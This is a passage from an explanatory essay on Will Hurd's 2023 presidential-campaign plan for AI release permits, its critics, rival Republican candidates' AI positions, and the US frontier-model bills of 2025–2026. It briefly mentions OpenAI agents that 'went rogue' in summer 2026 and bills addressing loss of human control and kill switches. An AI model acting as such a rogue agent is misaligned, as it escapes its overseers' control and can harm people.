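The leaders of that subcommittee, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for legislation on 8 September, twelve days before Hurd's plan. They wanted an independent oversight body to license advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, as well as AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, control the quality of its data and report incidents. The body could audit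 applicants, and people harmed by AI could sue. The framework was a short outline with no deadline for licensing decisions, but it explained how licensing would work in more detail than Hurd's two sentences did. It also shows that Hurd was not the only Republican who supported licensing, though Hawley was not running for president.

Altman later changed his mind. In May 2025 he told senators that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", Goldman reported in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (2025). A year later, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (2026), he was urging lawmakers to reject mandatory approval before release, which he had once proposed, and to give the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, more money and scientists to test models.

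Altman partly returned to his earlier position that summer. On 29 July, after two of OpenAI's agents went rogue, he said he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). In September he welcomed "a federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements for frontier AI", though he did not think companies should wait for one. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reports that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly. So OpenAI says it now begins its safety checks earlier than Hurd would have required.

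### Would a permit protect big companies?

Opponents of licensing have long warned of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies bend the rules to their own advantage. The Lowdown Blog (2023) identified the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the R Street Institute as the leading Washington groups worried that AI rules would favour a few dominant companies such as OpenAI. Hurd's rival Vivek Ramaswamy was also suspicious of regulation proposed by large AI companies.

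The usual reply is that a permit for frontier models would not affect small companies. Hadfield puts the cost of training such a model in the tens of millions of dollars, and anyone who can afford that can afford an application. The argument holds as long as the threshold rises with the technology. If the threshold stays fixed while training gets cheaper, start-ups will soon need permits too.

Altman's lobbying against mandatory approval in 2026 also makes it harder to believe that licensing is simply a way to favor OpenAI. But companies could still shape the standard in their favor later, when officials write it, because they know the most about their own models. Ball thinks the leading developers' own safety frameworks are the best starting point for that standard. He may be right, but smaller competitors would have reason to worry that it would favor the leading developers.

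### Would it help China?

In its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, the R Street Institute argued that the January 2025 release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had made American leadership in AI more urgent. It also quoted Vice President JD Vance's warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Altman told the Senate in May 2025 that the American lead over China was "not a huge amount of time". Ball argues that developers recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of waiting is expensive.

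Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* replies that rushing untrustworthy models to market scares customers away and does nothing for leadership. That is true of models that fail badly, but less so of a good model delayed while waiting for a permit.

Because Hurd's permit applies only at release, American developers could keep training new models and using them internally while they waited. The delay would cost them sales and eventually some of the money for the next model, but it would not stop their research. A firm deadline for decisions would limit those losses. Congress could make approval automatic if NIST missed the deadline, though an understaffed NIST would then approve models it had not examined. Applying the permit only at release also leaves internal use uncovered, and Hurd could cover it only by accepting more delay.

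### Can anyone define "powerful"?

The easiest way to define a powerful model is by the amount of computing used to train it, which a developer knows in advance. But Ball points out that a capability that takes enormous computing power today will take much less in six to eighteen months, so a fixed threshold would soon miss dangerous models. The definition Hurd suggested in 2024, based mainly on autonomy and decision-making, is closer to what people worry about, but a developer might have to test a model thoroughly to find out whether it needed a permit.

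This objection is less serious than it looks, because a permit scheme could use computing power to decide who must apply and capability tests to decide who passes. Hadfield and two colleagues used a threshold in a similar way in July 2023, when they proposed that developers register any model larger than GPT-4, then the largest available. They meant the threshold to mark where the government knew too little, did not claim that danger began there, and expected it to move. Ball would go further by regulating the company instead of the model, which would also cover internal use. That is close to the licence for developers that Hurd supported in August 2023.

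### Would liability or registration be enough?

Some critics would rather rely on the courts than on permits. Hurd wanted both liability and a permit. The two work together because a lawsuit can compensate a bank's customers but can't undo an epidemic, which is the kind of harm a permit is meant to prevent. The argument for requiring registration instead of a permit is harder to answer.

Under Hadfield's proposal, a developer would tell the government, in confidence, how large its model was, what data it had used, what tests it had run and what risks it knew of, but would not have to pass a test. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, so the government could stop most commercial use by suspending the registration. China already registers algorithms and chatbots. California, New York and Illinois have taken a similar approach, with laws on transparency,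 safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Registration avoids the worst problem with Hurd's permit because officials can start without knowing what a safe model looks like and learn it from the disclosures. Its weakness is that officials can suspend a model only after it goes on sale, which does little good if the harm is immediate or the weights are already public. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that takes a middle course by giving the government power to block dangerous releases.

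On balance, Hurd was right that some models should not go on sale without government approval, but "powerful" is too broad a category and NIST had no standard to apply. Requiring developers to register all frontier models would have been a better start. Congress could then require a permit where officials can name and test for a catastrophic harm, such as substantial help in making a biological weapon. The permit requirement should cover internal use as well as sales.

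## How did the plan differ from his rivals' positions, and what became of it?

Most of Hurd's rivals had said little about AI when he published his plan. A month earlier, the Washington Examiner had asked the leading Republican campaigns where they stood, and of the five candidates it covered at length, only Nikki Haley's team replied. The newspaper found general agreement that something had to be done, but few details.

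### What the other candidates said about AI

Haley, a former ambassador to the United Nations, had not raised the subject on the campaign trail. Her spokesman called AI in China's hands a national security threat and said she would stop China from stealing American technology and work with tech companies "to establish ground rules". He did not explain what the rules would cover or whether they would be mandatory.

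Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida and then Trump's closest challenger, argued against regulation more directly. In Atlanta on 18 August, he said the big AI companies wanted rules "to protect them from competition", according to Bloomberg's *AI Regulations Would Enrich China, Limit Competition, DeSantis Says* (2023). He thought the rules would also entrench what he called "woke data sets" and help China. But in the same answer he said "there's got to be limits to what we're going to allow", and he promised not to let computers displace and overtake human beings. He would not set out a full policy because the technology was changing too fast.

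DeSantis probably disagreed with Hurd less than his rhetoric suggested. A president who meant to stop computers from overtaking people would need some way to keep dangerous models off the market, such as requiring permits. But DeSantis never said which limits he had in mind.

Vivek Ramaswamy, a biotechnology entrepreneur, had said more about AI than any other candidate except Hurd. He opposed outright bans and wanted lawmakers to "set clear rules for who bears liability" when AI has unforeseen consequences. He arguably went further on liability than Hurd, although he didn't say who should be liable. Hurd would have relied on existing law, even where it doesn't hold the developer liable.

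Hurd and Ramaswamy disagreed about restricting AI in advance. Ramaswamy told Fox News in spring 2023 that the United States should not constrain AI development in ways that China did not. Hurd's permit conflicts with that position because it would bind American developers whatever China did. Ramaswamy did want one restriction, that AI should not take on human-like characteristics when dealing with people.

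Trump had acted on AI as president but had no current position on it. He launched an American AI initiative in 2019, and the next year his administration put more than $1 billion into research centres for AI and quantum computing. He had said little about the subject since, though his campaign used AI-generated images in its advertising. Senator Tim Scott had attended at least one Senate session on AI but had not announced a view.

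Two other candidates were more interested in using AI. Francis Suarez, the mayor of Miami, launched a chatbot in July to answer questions about his positions, and he named AI, quantum computing and cryptocurrency as fields in which the United States had to compete with China. Asa Hutchinson, a former governor of Arkansas, told Fox News in April that Congress should hold hearings on AI's risks to privacy and democracy. On 27 September, the day of a debate he was not in, he released a chatbot loaded with his speeches and policy positions, which his campaign's *Governor Hutchinson Unveils Interactive AI Interface* (2023) describes.

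Hurd's views on China were ordinary for the field, and other Republicans were also willing to regulate technology companies. In Marketplace's *How presidential candidates are talking about tech on the campaign trail* (2023), broadcast the day before Hurd's plan came out, the Semafor reporter Dave Weigel said that when the candidates talked about technology, they mostly talked about China and censorship. Trump wanted a "Digital Bill of Rights" to stop companies from censoring people, and DeSantis had signed a Florida law that let people sue over it. None of Hurd's 11 proposals dealt with censorship. He wanted to regulate because he thought the models themselves could be dangerous, and no other candidate had based a policy on that concern.

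### Was Hurd's plan the first?

Both Axios and *Will Hurd drops out of 2024 presidential race*, in the Texas Tribune, describe Hurd's AI plan as the first of the primary.

Hurd's AI plan appears to have been the first in the field, if a plan means a published document devoted to the subject. His included proposals on regulation, work and security. Marketplace surveyed the candidates just before its release and found no earlier plan. Ramaswamy had already proposed limits on human-like AI and then, in July, liability rules. Suarez had boasted in June of being the only candidate with a vision for competing with China, and AI was part of that vision. But these were remarks in interviews and posts on social media.

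The American Presidency Project's archive can't settle the question. Its page *Will Hurd*, a dated list of his campaign documents, includes a 3 July article called "Will Robots Take My Job?" but not the September plan. A list like this could just as easily omit another candidate's plan.

Being first with an AI plan was also a modest distinction, since no other candidate in the primary was hurrying to release one. In *Statement by Will Hurd on the Campaign's Next Steps* (2023), released a week after the plan, Hurd listed AI among the challenges that candidates were neglecting and wrote that "hopefully other candidates will follow my lead".

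### The end of the campaign

He wrote that statement because he had missed the second debate. Hurd said that more than 50,000 people had donated to his campaign, which met the party's requirement, and that he had reached 3 percent in New Hampshire polling. He did much worse in national polls. The Texas Tribune reports that he rarely got more than 1 percent, and Kilander (2023), in *Ex-GOP congressman Will Hurd drops out of 2024 race and endorses rival*, gives his average as about 0.2 percent.

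Hurd said he had "narrowly missed the cut", which understated how far he was from qualifying. Debaters also had to sign a pledge to support the eventual nominee, and he refused because he would never back Trump. Better polls would not have got him onto the stage unless he changed his mind or the party changed its rules. He had also missed the first debate.

He withdrew on 9 October, 19 days after publishing the plan, and endorsed Haley. In his withdrawal statement, he again gave AI as one of his reasons for running, alongside the "Cold War" with China and the southern border.

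There is no evidence that the AI plan lost Hurd the nomination or even many votes. His support was already tiny when he released it. He had entered the race last, with less money and name recognition than many of his rivals, and he attacked Trump in a primary that Trump dominated. An Iowa audience had booed him in July for saying that Trump was running to stay out of prison. The plan did not revive his campaign either, but a web page on AI was unlikely to do that in under three weeks.

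There is no sign that Haley adopted Hurd's ideas either. He endorsed her for her grasp of foreign policy and her willingness to offer a different vision from Trump's, and he did not make AI a condition of his support. Her earlier promise of ground rules could have meant either permits or a voluntary code that companies could ignore. She left the race in March 2024.

### What Hurd said afterwards

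In his January 2024 article for POLITICO Magazine, Hurd repeated all three of the plan's regulatory proposals, as The Hill reported, and this time named NIST as the agency that would handle the permits.

He also asked for standards that were "agreed upon" as well as safe and reliable, which suggests that officials would not simply invent the test. But Hurd did not say whose agreement was needed. If developers had to agree, they could hold out for a weak standard, the danger Buchanan had raised at Hurd's 2018 hearing.

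By 2025 Hurd was chief strategy officer of Chaos Industries, a defence technology company that makes counter-drone systems. In May he discussed rapid advances in AI, global threats and political division on a podcast, Coffee with Ken's *American Reboot* (2025). In August he talked about selling to the Pentagon and the lessons of the war in Ukraine on Newcomer's *Will Hurd on Silicon Valley's Defense-Tech Gold Rush* (2025). The published summaries of these conversations do not list AI permits among the topics, but this does not show that he had dropped the idea.

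### Biden's order and the fight over state laws

Federal policy moved towards Hurd's position soon after he left the race, and then away from it. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. This applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a level that no released model was known to have reached. The order also directed NIST to write testing guidelines.

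The order resembled Hurd's plan in its concern with powerful models and its choice of agency. But it gave no official the power to stop a model's release, so a developer that reported bad test results could still release it. The order was closer to the registration scheme that Hadfield and her colleagues had proposed in July than to a permit system.

Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order. Trump, who had said almost nothing about AI as a candidate in the summer of 2023, repealed it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The repeal ended the government's main reporting requirement for frontier models.

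Republicans in Congress then turned to preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. Ted Cruz, by then chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, backed a ban on state AI regulation in the 2025 budget bill. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Hurd's plan did not address state laws, so we can't tell from it which side he would have taken.

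Between those two attempts, Cruz released a "light-touch" framework and an accompanying bill. He said that people who create or use AI "still have to follow the same laws as everyone else", which is consistent with Hurd's first proposal. But the bill would let companies ask the government to waive federal regulations for two years at a time. Consumers would keep their right to sue for damages, but an AI company could still avoid rules that bind its competitors, whereas Hurd had wanted no special exemptions.

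Hurd's call for protection against deepfakes had more support. Senators Amy Klobuchar and Marsha Blackburn co-sponsored the NO FAKES Act, which would hold platforms and individuals liable for deepfakes of people who had not consented, with some exceptions for protected speech.

### The bills of 2026

In 2026, members of Congress proposed several ways to control powerful models. The proposals differ most in what the government could do about a model it thought was dangerous.

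| Proposal | Main federal power | Resemblance to Hurd's permit |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan's bill | Fine developers that break safety requirements | Weak: nobody approves a model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a slowdown or shutdown | Weak: the order comes in an emergency |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Test advanced systems | Partial: testing is compulsory, but there is no pass mark |
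| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Block a release | Strong, though release might not need prior approval |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first of these in June as a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with revenue above $500 million a year would have to publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the leading laboratories would face audits twice a year.

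That is much more exact than Hurd's "safe, reliable". The frameworks would also have to cover models that a company uses internally, which his permit would not. But the developer would set its own thresholds for when a model was too risky, and could release the model without anyone's consent.

The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from dealing with new harms. By September, Obernolte and Trahan had introduced a bill that kept both the frameworks and the three-year preemption. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports Trahan's argument that the bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can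 see it", instead of inside the national security agencies. Hurd, a former spy, had also chosen the Commerce Department, since NIST is part of it.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), from Lieu's office. The secretary could use that power only in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It would be a useful addition to a permit, since officials will sometimes approve a model that turns out to be dangerous, but a poor replacement for one if the damage happened before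 anyone gave the order.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing shortly before Hurd's plan, introduced a narrower bill. The Energy Department would test advanced AI for dangers including loss of human control, and a developer that refused to take part could not deploy its system. The government would see a model before the public did, but a developer that cooperated could deploy the model even if it did badly on the tests. In September 2026 the two senators pressed for a vote, writing in a letter that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

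The proposal closest to Hurd's permit came from Cruz, Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. As Stan describes their negotiations, AI developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block some models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions.

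A power to block may still differ from a permit, because a company might be free to sell a model unless an official objected. An overworked agency would then let models through by default. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models, and if that had to happen before every release, the two systems would be nearly the same. When Reuters reported on the talks in September, the senators had published no text and were still arguing about who should run the tests.

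There's no evidence that Hurd influenced these bills. No sponsor quoted in the coverage credits him, and Altman, Hawley and Blumenthal had all proposed licensing before his plan came out. The June 2026 order on voluntary testing and the rogue agents of that summer are also much more likely explanations for Congress's interest than a plan posted online during a short campaign three years earlier.

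The objections had not changed much since 2023. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said in September that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, still planned another kill-switch bill and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, but senators expected no such proposals to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

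The Senate negotiations had stalled by the end of that month. Cruz said he was frustrated and that his committee could no longer take up a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). That left only the lame-duck session between the election and 3 January 2027, when a new Congress takes office. Any bill not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.
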